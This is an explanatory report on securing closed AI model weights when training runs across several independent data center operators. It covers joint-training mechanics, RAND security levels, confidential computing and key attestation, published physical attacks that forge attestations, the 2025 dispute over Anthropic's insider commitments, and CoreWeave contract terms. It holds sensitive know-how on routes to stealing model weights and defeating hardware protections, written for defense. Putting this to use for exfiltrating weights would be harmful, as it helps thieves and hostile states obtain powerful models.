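# Permissioned consortia of vetted compute providers for training closed AI models

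## What a consortium of vetted compute providers is

A permissioned consortium of vetted compute providers is a closed group of independent data center companies whose machines an artificial intelligence (AI) developer uses to train a model it wants to keep secret. "Permissioned" means that the developer, or the group as a whole, examines each company and then binds it by agreement before it can join. The members may all sign one agreement, or each may have its own contract with the developer. The developer owns the model and directs its training, while the member companies, or operators, run the buildings and machines.

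A closed model is one whose developer does not share its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 specialists on the subject, the weights need guarding above all else because anyone with a copy needs little more than machines to run it on, while reproducing them takes the training data, computing power and know-how that went into the original. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so they are slow to smuggle out over a network, but disks holding them fit in a bag.

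A developer could in principle hide the weights from the operators with cryptographic methods that keep data unreadable to them even while their machines compute on it. Of these methods, confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates and encrypts data in use, is the closest to practical use in large-scale training. Without such protection, the developer must rely on contracts, audits, staff vetting and the choice of a country whose laws it trusts. It is unclear how well these substitutes protect the weights, and how the risk of theft changes as more operators join.

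The providers in a consortium are separate employers with their own security teams, but the developer knows who they are and can sue them. When a company trains a model on its own sites, one employer sets the rules for everyone who enters and one security team is accountable for the result. An open network lets anyone with suitable hardware take part, and it can't keep the weights from participants because they hold them. A recent example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on volunteers' machines, which Rahman (2026) cites in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* as evidence that large training runs can work over slow connections.

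### Who controls what in a rented data center

"The operator" is shorthand for a stack of companies, several of which can reach hardware that the developer's own staff may never have seen.

The landlord owns the land and building and may also arrange the power. Its staff control the gates, electricity and cooling. They may well have keys to the machine rooms, but they don't have passwords for the machines.

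The operator's staff install servers, replace failed parts, administer the network and control the low-level software that starts each machine. In an ordinary cloud service, the operator also runs its own software between the customer and the hardware. A customer who rents bare metal gets whole machines without that software, which removes one route to the model weights. The operator's technicians still have physical control of the machines, and on an unprotected machine that is eventually enough to reach the weights.

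Large training runs keep maintenance contractors busy. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes training networks with millions of links, several of which may drop out and recover in a single minute. While training a recent frontier model, OpenAI's engineers had to reboot four major switches, and a new network protocol let them do so without coordinating with the team that ran the job. Technicians can also now repair many links that are still in service. This makes training more reliable, but it also means that people routinely handle the equipment during a run, and those in charge of the run need not know about each visit. A visitor would need little time or money to compromise a device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of one.

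Code from suppliers of chips, network equipment and software runs on every machine in the data center, even if the suppliers never enter it. OpenAI developed its protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and thanked the network company Arista for helping to deploy it. RAND lists suppliers among the routes to the model weights, through both the equipment and code they provide and the information they hold.

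The developer works remotely. It writes the training code, holds the accounts and decides which of its own employees may handle the weights. It can monitor any status data the machines send, but it cannot see who is physically near them unless the operator lets it.

Some companies operate at several of these layers. Google designs chips, runs data centers, sells cloud services and builds models that compete with its customers' models. In other arrangements, the layers are divided among different companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, published by the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), uses the prospectus to work out who owns what. Anthropic had spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the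 year and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. The buildings and hardware are on the balance sheets of landlords, construction firms, chip lessors and cloud providers. Under a newer scheme, Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others run for it. Fluidstack is a named provider of data center operations. Each company in such a chain has less power than a cloud provider that does everything, but an insider (anyone whose job gives access to the machines, the buildings or the control software) may work for any of four or five employers at a single site.

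### Who trains and serves where in 2026

Anthropic's suppliers are the best documented. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that Amazon is its primary cloud provider and training partner. The table lists its main agreements with operators. The Nscale entry comes from *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the others come from a TechInformed list. CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

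| Operator | Date | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity in the Azure cloud |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | Purpose-built data centers in Texas and New York |
| Google, with Broadcom | April 2026 | Several gigawatts of TPU capacity, from 2027 |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | Capacity to develop and deploy Claude models |
| Amazon | April 2026 (expansion) | Up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity to train and run Claude |
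| SpaceX | May 2026 | The Colossus 1 supercomputer |
| Nscale | August 2026 | Six years of capacity at a campus in West Virginia |

The SpaceX agreement is unusual because Claude runs on machines owned by a direct competitor, whose AI division makes Grok. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and that the agreement is meant to provide capacity for the Claude Pro and Claude Max subscription plans.

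Anthropic's three big cloud suppliers are also its rivals, investors and customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors these companies may "gain insight" into its business and put their own computing needs first. The warning concerns commercial information, and Anthropic does not suggest that a supplier would copy its weights. Part of the solution is a new scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which, according to Forlini, Anthropic's partners will secure the sites and manage them from day to day. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks on a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic would rent directly from a data center company and rely less on the cloud providers. Anthropic would still depend on an outside operator in both cases, but the operator would have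 no model of its own to sell.

OpenAI trains its frontier models on machines that belong to at least two other companies. Its engineers name Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers and a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle built and runs. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) also lists Amazon's cloud and specialist GPU companies among the places where OpenAI trains or serves its models.

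Agreements like these cover three activities that are easy to confuse. A developer can serve a finished model from many operators' machines, as Anthropic does from Colossus 1. It can train different models, or different stages of one model, at different operators. Or it can train one model on the machines of two or more operators at the same time, which is a joint run. Anthropic has software, which Forlini describes as a kind of router, that assigns work to different chips in different clouds. Such a router could be used for any of the three activities, so its existence isn't evidence for one over the others.

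Serving a model from outside operators' machines carries much of the same theft risk as training it jointly on them. The machines that answer customers' questions need all the weights, so a developer that serves from seven operators has already accepted most of the exposure, at least for models it has released. A joint run extends that exposure to a model that nobody outside the company has used, perhaps before the developer knows what the model can do. It could also expose the training code and some of the data to the operators.

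### How a joint run works

The commonest method is to give each site a copy of the model and a share of the data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets out the steps. Suppose that five sites start with the same weights, *w*. The developer takes the next batch of training text and gives each site a fifth of it. Each site runs its share through the model and computes a gradient, a list with one small correction for every weight. The sites then send one another their gradients, *g₁* to *g₅*, average them, and all make the same change:

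*w*(new) = *w* − *r* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + *g₃* + *g₄* + *g₅*) / 5

Here *r* sets the step size. (Working systems process the average in more elaborate ways before applying it.) All five sites now have identical new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Each site normally holds all of the model's weights because, to compute its gradient, it has to pass text forward through every layer and then trace the errors back through every layer. Besides this working copy, there are checkpoints, the saved versions from which a run restarts after a failure.

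Long distances between sites need not slow training much. Epoch AI, a research group, modeled a hypothetical training run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber, with 10 gigawatts of power in total. Processing each batch would take about 4.8 seconds and exchanging data between sites about 0.22 seconds, so even in the worst case the run would last about 5 percent longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. But in this design, each site must send its neighbors a model's worth of data every few seconds as part of normal training. That conflicts with one of the stronger defenses against theft, a hard limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

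A family of methods named DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, during which the copies drift apart a little, and then the sites average their changes. Rahman estimates that a model of 250 billion parameters whose copies synchronize every 50 steps loses about 9 percent of its effective computing power to the drift. Covenant-72B's developers also compressed their updates 146-fold with hardly any loss of quality. Later variants allow different kinds of chips in one run, which helps a consortium because one operator may have Trainium chips and another Nvidia's. Each site still holds a copy of the weights under these methods. Rahman defines a replica, the basic unit of a DiLoCo run, as a machine or group of machines that contains such a copy. Developers can instead divide the model itself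 between sites, but this is less efficient.

Several runs come close to a joint run across operators. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighboring data center buildings, and Nvidia tested this kind of split on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In November 2025 Microsoft linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometers apart, so that they could work on one job. GeekWire reported that the linked machines would train models for OpenAI as well as Microsoft. But both sites belong to Microsoft, so a developer that trains across them still uses only one operator.

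As of December 2026, no one has publicly reported training a closed model jointly across independent operators. OpenAI's engineers describe training in Abilene and at Fairwater, but don't describe a single run that spanned both. CoreWeave sells software for training across clouds and has announced a direct fiber link to Google's cloud. Xander Dunn of the AI company Periodic Labs, a CoreWeave customer, mentions large jobs on CoreWeave's machines and on other providers', but these were most likely separate jobs. The closest example is only a public-sector plan, in the slides of the talk *boom scaling laws workshop 2025* (2025), to train a 14-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo at three or more European institutions.

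The silence is weak evidence that no such run has happened. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, and few of their developers disclose what hardware they used, even though they give their weights away. Developers of closed models have less reason to disclose this. Still, there are practical reasons to think joint runs are rare. CoreWeave says connecting two clouds often takes months. SpaceX had trouble connecting even its own sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that network delays and mismatched chips had hampered the company's efforts to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large sites for as long as they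 can find enough power for them.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a safeguard for model weights is good enough depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's scale, which is used in several later sections, ranks safeguards by the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate, opportunistic effort | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
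| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A consortium whose operators stop at SL2 therefore has no defense against a dishonest technician. SL4 adds confidential computing "when available"; in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology promising but not ready for production. RAND also judged SL5 out of reach at the time and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

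The upper levels are less settled than they appear in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens.

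RAND wrote the scale for a single AI company that secures its own systems. RAND also notes that securing one copy of the weights well doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, so a consortium's joint run has the security level of its least secure operator. If four operators are at SL3 and one is at SL2, the run is at SL2.

### One developer, five operators

The rest of this report uses one example. A developer trains a closed model in a joint run on the machines of five operators, which are independent companies, each with its own building, staff and contractors. All five have passed the developer's vetting and signed its contract. Their machines offer no cryptographic protection. The developer splits the data between them as described above, so each operator's machines hold all the weights throughout the run. This report calls any operator whose machines hold all the weights at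 some point in the run a full-copy operator, so all five are full-copy operators.

Five companies is a reasonable number, given that Anthropic alone has agreements with seven. The five may differ a lot in how carefully they hire, how often they let contractors in and which government can give them orders. A thief needs only one of the five copies of the model and can choose which company to steal it from.

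## What an operator with physical control can take, and what encryption changes

Chips normally need numbers in unencrypted form to compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet fast or scalable enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). So throughout training, the weights exist in unencrypted form somewhere inside an operator's machines, whatever protection those machines offer.

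Confidential computing limits where data is readable to a smaller part of the machine and is designed to keep the operator out of that part. The hardware isolates this part, called an enclave, so that other software cannot read its memory. The hardware then signs an attestation, which is a statement of what it is and what software it runs. A key service releases the key to the weights only if the attestation is valid.

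In the five-operator example, the machines provide none of these protections, so the developer relies on contracts, audits, vetting and the choice of country. Administrators could read the memory, and the developer relies on contracts and vetting to ensure that they are unwilling to. Audits show only what software the machines were running when the auditor visited. Nothing really replaces a key service that withholds keys from an altered machine, so the developer depends on the operator to notice and report the alteration. The choice of country affects which governments can order an operator to open a machine and which courts would hear the developer's complaint.

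### Where the weights are readable during a training step

Any competent operator encrypts its disks and network links, but this is not cryptographic protection in the sense used here, because the operator's machines decrypt the data before they use it.

The run starts from a checkpoint on disk. Disk encryption protects the checkpoint if someone steals the drive, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Many cloud customers store the key in the cloud company's own key service for convenience. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the cloud company has both network and physical access to that service and could bypass its rules. A developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, but it still has to send the key to the operator's machines when training starts.

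The weights then travel from the disks to the training machines, and link encryption protects them only until they arrive. The five sites exchange gradients, which are nearly as sensitive as the weights. Someone with one old checkpoint, the training settings and a record of every averaged gradient since then could apply the same updates and reconstruct the current model. It is unclear how well encryption protects long links against the strongest attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft of requirements for RAND's top security level, lists this as an open question even for links with several encryption devices in series.

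AI chips are attached to an ordinary computer, the host, which decrypts the checkpoint and sends the weights to them. If the host is unprotected, any of its administrators can read the weights while they are in its memory. An enclave on the host prevents even the operating system from reading that memory. Alternatively, the host can send encrypted weights to a chip that decrypts them itself, so the host never has a readable copy.

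The weights are in the chips' own memory for most of the training run. The host computer controls an unprotected chip, so an administrator can copy the chip's memory using debugging features such as memory dumps. Confidential computing disables these features and blocks the host's access to the chip's memory, but the weights are still unencrypted inside the chip while it computes.

A leading model is too big for one chip, so chips in the same building constantly exchange pieces of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the security of these links in their paper. After one or many training steps, the machines write a new checkpoint to disk, and an insecure backup of it can undo all the other protection.

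| Place | What is there | Without cryptographic protection | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Checkpoints | Safe if someone steals a disk, readable to anyone who can use the key | Only an enclave with a valid attestation gets the key |
| Links between sites | Gradients | Encrypted on the way, readable in the machines at each end | Encrypted until they are inside an enclave |
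| Host memory | Weights on their way to and from the chips | Readable to administrators | Closed to administrators, or holds only encrypted weights |
| Chip memory | The weights, throughout the run | Readable through the host | Readable only inside the chip |
| Links between chips | Pieces of the computation | Readable to anyone who can tap the link | Depends on whether the chips encrypt this traffic |

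A developer's own access rules do little to protect the items marked readable in the third column. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes a system in which any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. These rules apply to people who request access, so they do not stop a data center technician who goes directly to the machine.

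### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), prompted a public argument about what operators can take. Under its early versions, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. In 2025 the protections for Anthropic's strongest models were called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy promised that Anthropic would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it counted corporate espionage teams among those attackers. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it released its first model under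 ASL-3.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. The post appeared on LessWrong, the online forum he runs. The regions where Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude suggested to him that Anthropic was sending its weights to many of their ordinary data centers. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give a team as much time with the machines as it wanted, and that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights. The company could alter its own access logs, and Anthropic would be unlikely to find out because it probably had no cameras or tamper-proof logs in those buildings. The hosts also compete with Anthropic, so such a team would be a corporate espionage team of the kind covered by Anthropic's Responsible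 Scaling Policy (RSP).

Habryka complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do. He thought such a theft unlikely, and he didn't call the company's choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed controls that its partners must match, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and protections against insiders. These controls would stop many thefts, but the list does not include encryption of data in use or specific rules about who may open a machine.

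Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued instead that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because the attackers would be insiders. People with legitimate access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons regardless of who employs them, and Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to support this broad reading. He also appealed to the policy's purpose. At that level of capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups obtaining a dangerous model, and a large cloud company that stole Claude would add little to that danger. He also doubted that executives would order such a theft.

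Both readings have some basis in the text. The footnote defined sophisticated insiders by their access and didn't mention who employs them, which supports Karnofsky's broad reading. But it was attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy covered partners' data centers under a separate heading. Anthropic's May 2025 report also classified attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as supply chain attacks. Habryka argued that, under the broad reading, Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a competing company, and a theft by that person would not count as a failure under the policy. A commenter who searched RAND's report on the same question found one passage that names company employees as an example of insiders, which seems to leave room for others. Nearly all the other passages on insider threats mention only employees.

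Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with *authorized* access to the weights. A technician who can touch the machines but has no such authorization was therefore within the policy's scope after all, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. He guessed that even someone who could log in to the same machine would find it hard to get the weights out, though he was not confident of this. The disagreement was now mostly about an engineering question, whether someone with access to the machine but not to the weights could take the weights anyway.

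### Locking administrators out with Nitro

The best technical reply to Habryka came from a commenter who pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software on which its cloud servers run. Amazon designed Nitro without operator access, so there is no master account, even for maintenance, and no mechanism for any Amazon employee to reach a customer's data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would compromise these claims. The commenter offered Nitro as an example of what any competent cloud company does, and argued that being near a server is different from having access to what runs on it.

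This is a good answer to a large part of Habryka's worry. Most people at a cloud company who might be tempted to look at a customer's model have only login access, and on a system like Nitro that doesn't let them see the model. Amazon also puts the guarantee in its service terms, so violating it would be a breach of contract.

The Nitro design is a weaker answer to the case Habryka had in mind, in which a team has unlimited time with the hardware. He replied that protections have a long history of failing against such access, and that a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights from a typical rack. NCC Group's 2023 report, *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims*, examined the design and its programming interfaces, so a favorable finding is little evidence that the system would withstand someone who takes the machine apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that outsiders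 find it difficult to verify restrictions of this kind, and they cite NCC Group's review as the verification for Nitro, so a customer who wants to know whether the restrictions work has to trust an audit.

Another commenter argued that cloud companies seldom offer an arrangement in which the customer need not trust them at all. They compensate with locked rooms, monitoring, staff checks and limited access to keys, and the commenter said Habryka had not shown that these were inadequate. If Anthropic had worked hard to confirm that Amazon's protections against insiders were sound, and kept confirming it, the commenter thought the risk would be much lower. This is a fair point that applies to consortia generally, and it is the best argument for vetted operators. It is strongest when the threat is an employee acting alone, because the executives Habryka worried about control these safeguards.

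Nobody outside the companies can settle the matter on the public evidence. Habryka inferred the state of the data centers from where Claude was sold and from Anthropic's published list of improvements it would like to see. Anthropic answered with assurances it could not document without helping attackers. The physical attacks described below, which academic teams published shortly before the post, support Habryka's position on the narrow question of whether the hardware itself can keep out a skilled team that has it on a workbench.

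The operators in a consortium may not all have a design like Amazon's. The five operators might include one with something like Nitro and four that rent out bare metal. Each of those four would still control the low-level software that starts its machines, so the developer would have to ask each one what protects that software.

### What Anthropic's later policies say

Habryka suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, it could use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision, but he had also come to think that the policy was too detailed.

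Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has the list of attackers that the dispute was about. It still does not define "insider" or specify whether the term covers compute providers' staff. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and safeguards that hold even against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". "Other insiders" would naturally include people who are not employees, but the policy's next paragraph mentions only employees and contractors.

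In the policy's history, Anthropic justifies the May 2025 exclusion by saying that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That sounds like a description of Anthropic's own staff. If the exclusion was also meant to cover technicians and managers at three cloud companies, the explanation left out a large group, though how large was disputed.

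In October 2026 Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to the goals on its public safety roadmap, explaining that these matter more as it builds data centers and uses more bare-metal servers. It had also built prototypes of work environments isolated from outside networks. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the isolation would slow people down, and Anthropic did not focus on corresponding physical controls.

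### What confidential computing requires of operators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system for inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. They assume that an attacker already controls everything outside the enclave, including the operator's network, its storage and the host machine. The weights arrive in encrypted form, and the enclave gets the key in four steps:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the software.
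2. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service.
3. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave opens the reply with its private key, which has never left it, and decrypts the weights.

The operator carries messages between the enclave and the key service but can't read the reply. For this to work, the operator has to provide hardware that isolates the enclave and guarantee that nobody has leaked the key the hardware uses to sign attestations. It can also agree not to install its own management software inside the customer's machines and to limit its staff's administrative access, which can otherwise let them copy or reconfigure the customer's systems.

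The two companies also have to agree on the program that runs in the enclave, because it can read the weights and could leak them. Each needs to examine the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The paper's cleanest solution is for both companies to build the program independently and check that the results are identical.

The protection encryption provides depends heavily on where the key service runs. Using the operator's own service is most convenient, but it gives the operator a way to get the key. An intruder who breaks into the developer's account and has administrator rights can also change the service's rules and authorize decryption. Running the service on the developer's own machines removes the operator's access, but such a service is hard to build well. The third option is to generate and keep the key inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic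 read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this.

The AI chips need their own protection, and the better method is to use chips that can form their own enclaves. The operator can attach an older chip to the host's enclave, but the weights then cross from host to chip unencrypted, and the paper calls this arrangement "not airtight". In June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had confidential computing products that offered some, but not necessarily all, of the guarantees the paper asks for.

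The paper covers training only in a short passage, which gives two options for keeping weights confidential before a model is finished. The developer can harden ordinary training servers as well as it can and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has an encrypted copy, or it can do all of the training inside an enclave. The first option leaves the weights exposed throughout the run. Training inside an enclave is much more demanding than protected inference. An inference program can stay the same for months and even serve several models, but engineers keep changing their training code, and someone has to approve the new fingerprint each change produces. A joint run would also have to pass gradients between enclaves at five companies, possibly on chips from different makers with different attestation systems.

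Specialists still treat this as unfinished work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important AI security projects. It placed confidential computing for key AI components fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, so the ranking isn't wholly disinterested. But it is consistent with what Thiergart and colleagues found when they compared current chips with SL5's requirements.

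### Physical attacks on protected machines

Confidential computing was designed mainly to protect against hostile software. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that makers design their products to resist, exclude physical attacks. An operator is best placed to carry out such attacks. They also observe that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on an enclave in the host's processor. If the processor's protection fails, the AI chip's protection is in doubt too.

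In the autumn of 2025, academic teams in Europe and the United States used inexpensive equipment to physically attack current servers and defeat the protections that Intel and AMD build into their server processors. In the most damaging attacks, researchers extracted the secrets that processors use to sign their attestations. An attacker with those secrets could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and a key service would accept the valid signature and release the key. The forgery extended to Nvidia's confidential computing because it depends on the processor.

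Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Nvidia pointed to physical controls around the machines as a way to reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable from companies that sell to operators with guarded buildings, but they do little to reassure a developer that bought confidential computing to avoid depending on the operator, since the protection still relies on the operator's physical security.

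The teams got these results on their own machines, with no monitoring and no deadline. A thief would have to do the same work on monitored equipment in an operating data center, without causing a failure that brings an engineer to the rack. A key service can also refuse any machine that is not on a list of known ones, which makes a secret taken from any other server useless. This protects better against outsiders than against the operator, which owns the machines on the list.

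An attacker can also get around this protection without breaking the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues describe attacks that leak data by combining several operations, each of them authorized. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft mentions two promising approaches. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip verifies the whole sequence of tasks and the host's processor no longer has to be trusted. The other is to allow only a small set of programs that engineers have verified to be safe in combination. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to approach chip makers well before it needs the chips.

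### Which attackers each approach stops

The table compares the four non-technical safeguards with an operator's own software lock, such as Nitro, and with confidential computing, assuming each is set up well.

| Attacker | Contracts, audits, vetting, choice of country | Operator's software lock | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder in the operator's systems | Little effect, except where audits find weaknesses first | Stops most | Stops most |
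| Single technician | Deters many and catches some | Stops attempts by keyboard | Stops attempts by keyboard; a physical attack takes skill, equipment and time |
| Operator's management | Contracts deter; vetting and audits are weak | Weak, because the operator controls the lock | Stops orders to administrators, but not a patient physical attack |
| Capable state | Choice of country limits legal orders, but not spying | Raises the cost | Raises the cost further, but does not stop a top-priority operation |

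A remote intruder has signed no contract and passed no vetting, so protection depends almost entirely on technical measures. If the intruder has taken over an administrator's account at the operator, a good software lock or an enclave prevents them from reading anything useful through it. Neither helps if the intruder comes in through the developer's own accounts. Limits on outgoing traffic help somewhat in both cases, because they slow the copying of a very large file and give people more time to notice. Anthropic had put a preliminary version of these limits in place by May 2025.

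A technician can bypass network traffic limits by carrying a disk out of the building. Encryption removes the easy methods of theft, and the difficult ones require conspicuous work at a rack, which guards, cameras and a second person in the room are likely to catch. Without encryption, a consortium has to rely on vetting and supervising every technician at every site, including contractors who repair the network during a run.

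Managers can override a two-person rule, decide what the auditor sees, and control the vetting of everyone below them. What restrains them is mainly the contract and the damage that discovery would do to the company. An operator's software lock makes theft somewhat harder, since several engineers would have to help disable it and any of them could reveal the plan. Confidential computing adds more protection if a separate company makes the chips, because the managers then have to defeat hardware they did not design. That advantage largely disappears with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because the operator also designed them.

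A state can break in remotely, recruit a technician, pressure management or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. Thiergart and colleagues plan to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In addition to protected chips, their draft calls for machines with no connection to outside networks, shielded racks and two-person rules, and it confines each group of machines that holds weights to one building. They acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under these rules, which would rule out the five-operator run in its present form.

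## What contracts can deter and what they cannot recover

A contract gives an operator reasons not to take the weights, and it gives the developer a claim against an operator that takes them or carelessly lets someone else do so. It adds no technical protection to the machines. Most of these agreements are secret, but CoreWeave has filed two with the US securities regulator, with some figures, deadlines and other terms blacked out. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, covers ordinary cloud services, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025, covers bare metal. Neither sets up a consortium, but they show what terms a large AI developer can get from a neocloud.

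### Terms in two published contracts

| Term | CoreWeave with Meta | CoreWeave with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's access to the customer's data | As needed to provide the service, or as the law requires | Only as the law requires |
| Subcontractors | Need Meta's approval and must accept CoreWeave's duties | Need OpenAI's approval for core work; CoreWeave is liable for what they do |
| Breach notice | Immediately | Without undue delay |
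| Deletion | On request when the contract ends, after a recovery period | Zero-retention policy |
| Liability for a security breach | Capped, with no claim for lost profits | Capped, except for willful misconduct, gross negligence or breach of confidentiality |
| Sale of the operator | Meta may leave if the buyer is a direct competitor | OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse consent |

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave restricts access more strictly than Meta's does. CoreWeave may not "access, intercept, use, share or disclose" OpenAI's data except to obey the law, so a technician who looks at it for any other reason has broken the contract. Under Meta's contract, a technician caught looking at its files could claim to have been fixing something.

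The rules on subcontractors matter because people from four or five employers may work at a single site. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave must have each subcontractor expressly accept CoreWeave's own obligations. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave is liable for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own, so OpenAI need not work out which company employed the thief. A developer would do best to ask for both. In their draft for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues also have developers extend security requirements to subcontractors' own subcontractors. OpenAI's right of approval covers only work "materially related" to the service, and it is debatable whether that includes the work of a landlord's guards or electricians.

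CoreWeave must report any breach it discovers and, for OpenAI, preserve the evidence. In a joint run, the other four operators would also want to know, since the same thief may try them next. But under the published terms, CoreWeave may not tell outsiders about a breach of Meta's data without Meta's approval, and if OpenAI tests CoreWeave's defenses, the results count as CoreWeave's confidential information. A consortium would need a clause that lets the developer warn every member.

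Neither contract has an audit clause in its main text, though one may appear in the detailed security standards, which are in exhibits outside the filings. The main texts contain weaker substitutes. OpenAI can ask for information about the standards and can test the security by trying to break in, provided it hands over the results. Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't answer reasonable questions about security. If OpenAI wants stricter standards than those agreed, it must request them as a new feature and pay CoreWeave's costs plus a margin.

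Cloud companies' standard terms usually cap liability at about a year's fees. CoreWeave blacked out the amounts of both caps but not the main exceptions to them. If CoreWeave deliberately stole OpenAI's weights, that would be willful misconduct, and no cap would apply. If a security lapse let someone else steal them, the cap for security breaches would apply, unless OpenAI could show gross negligence or persuade a court that the lapse also broke the duty of confidentiality. Meta can't make the confidentiality argument, because it agreed with CoreWeave that a security breach is not a breach of confidentiality. Meta also gave up any claim for lost profits, which could be most of what a developer loses when a competitor gets its model.

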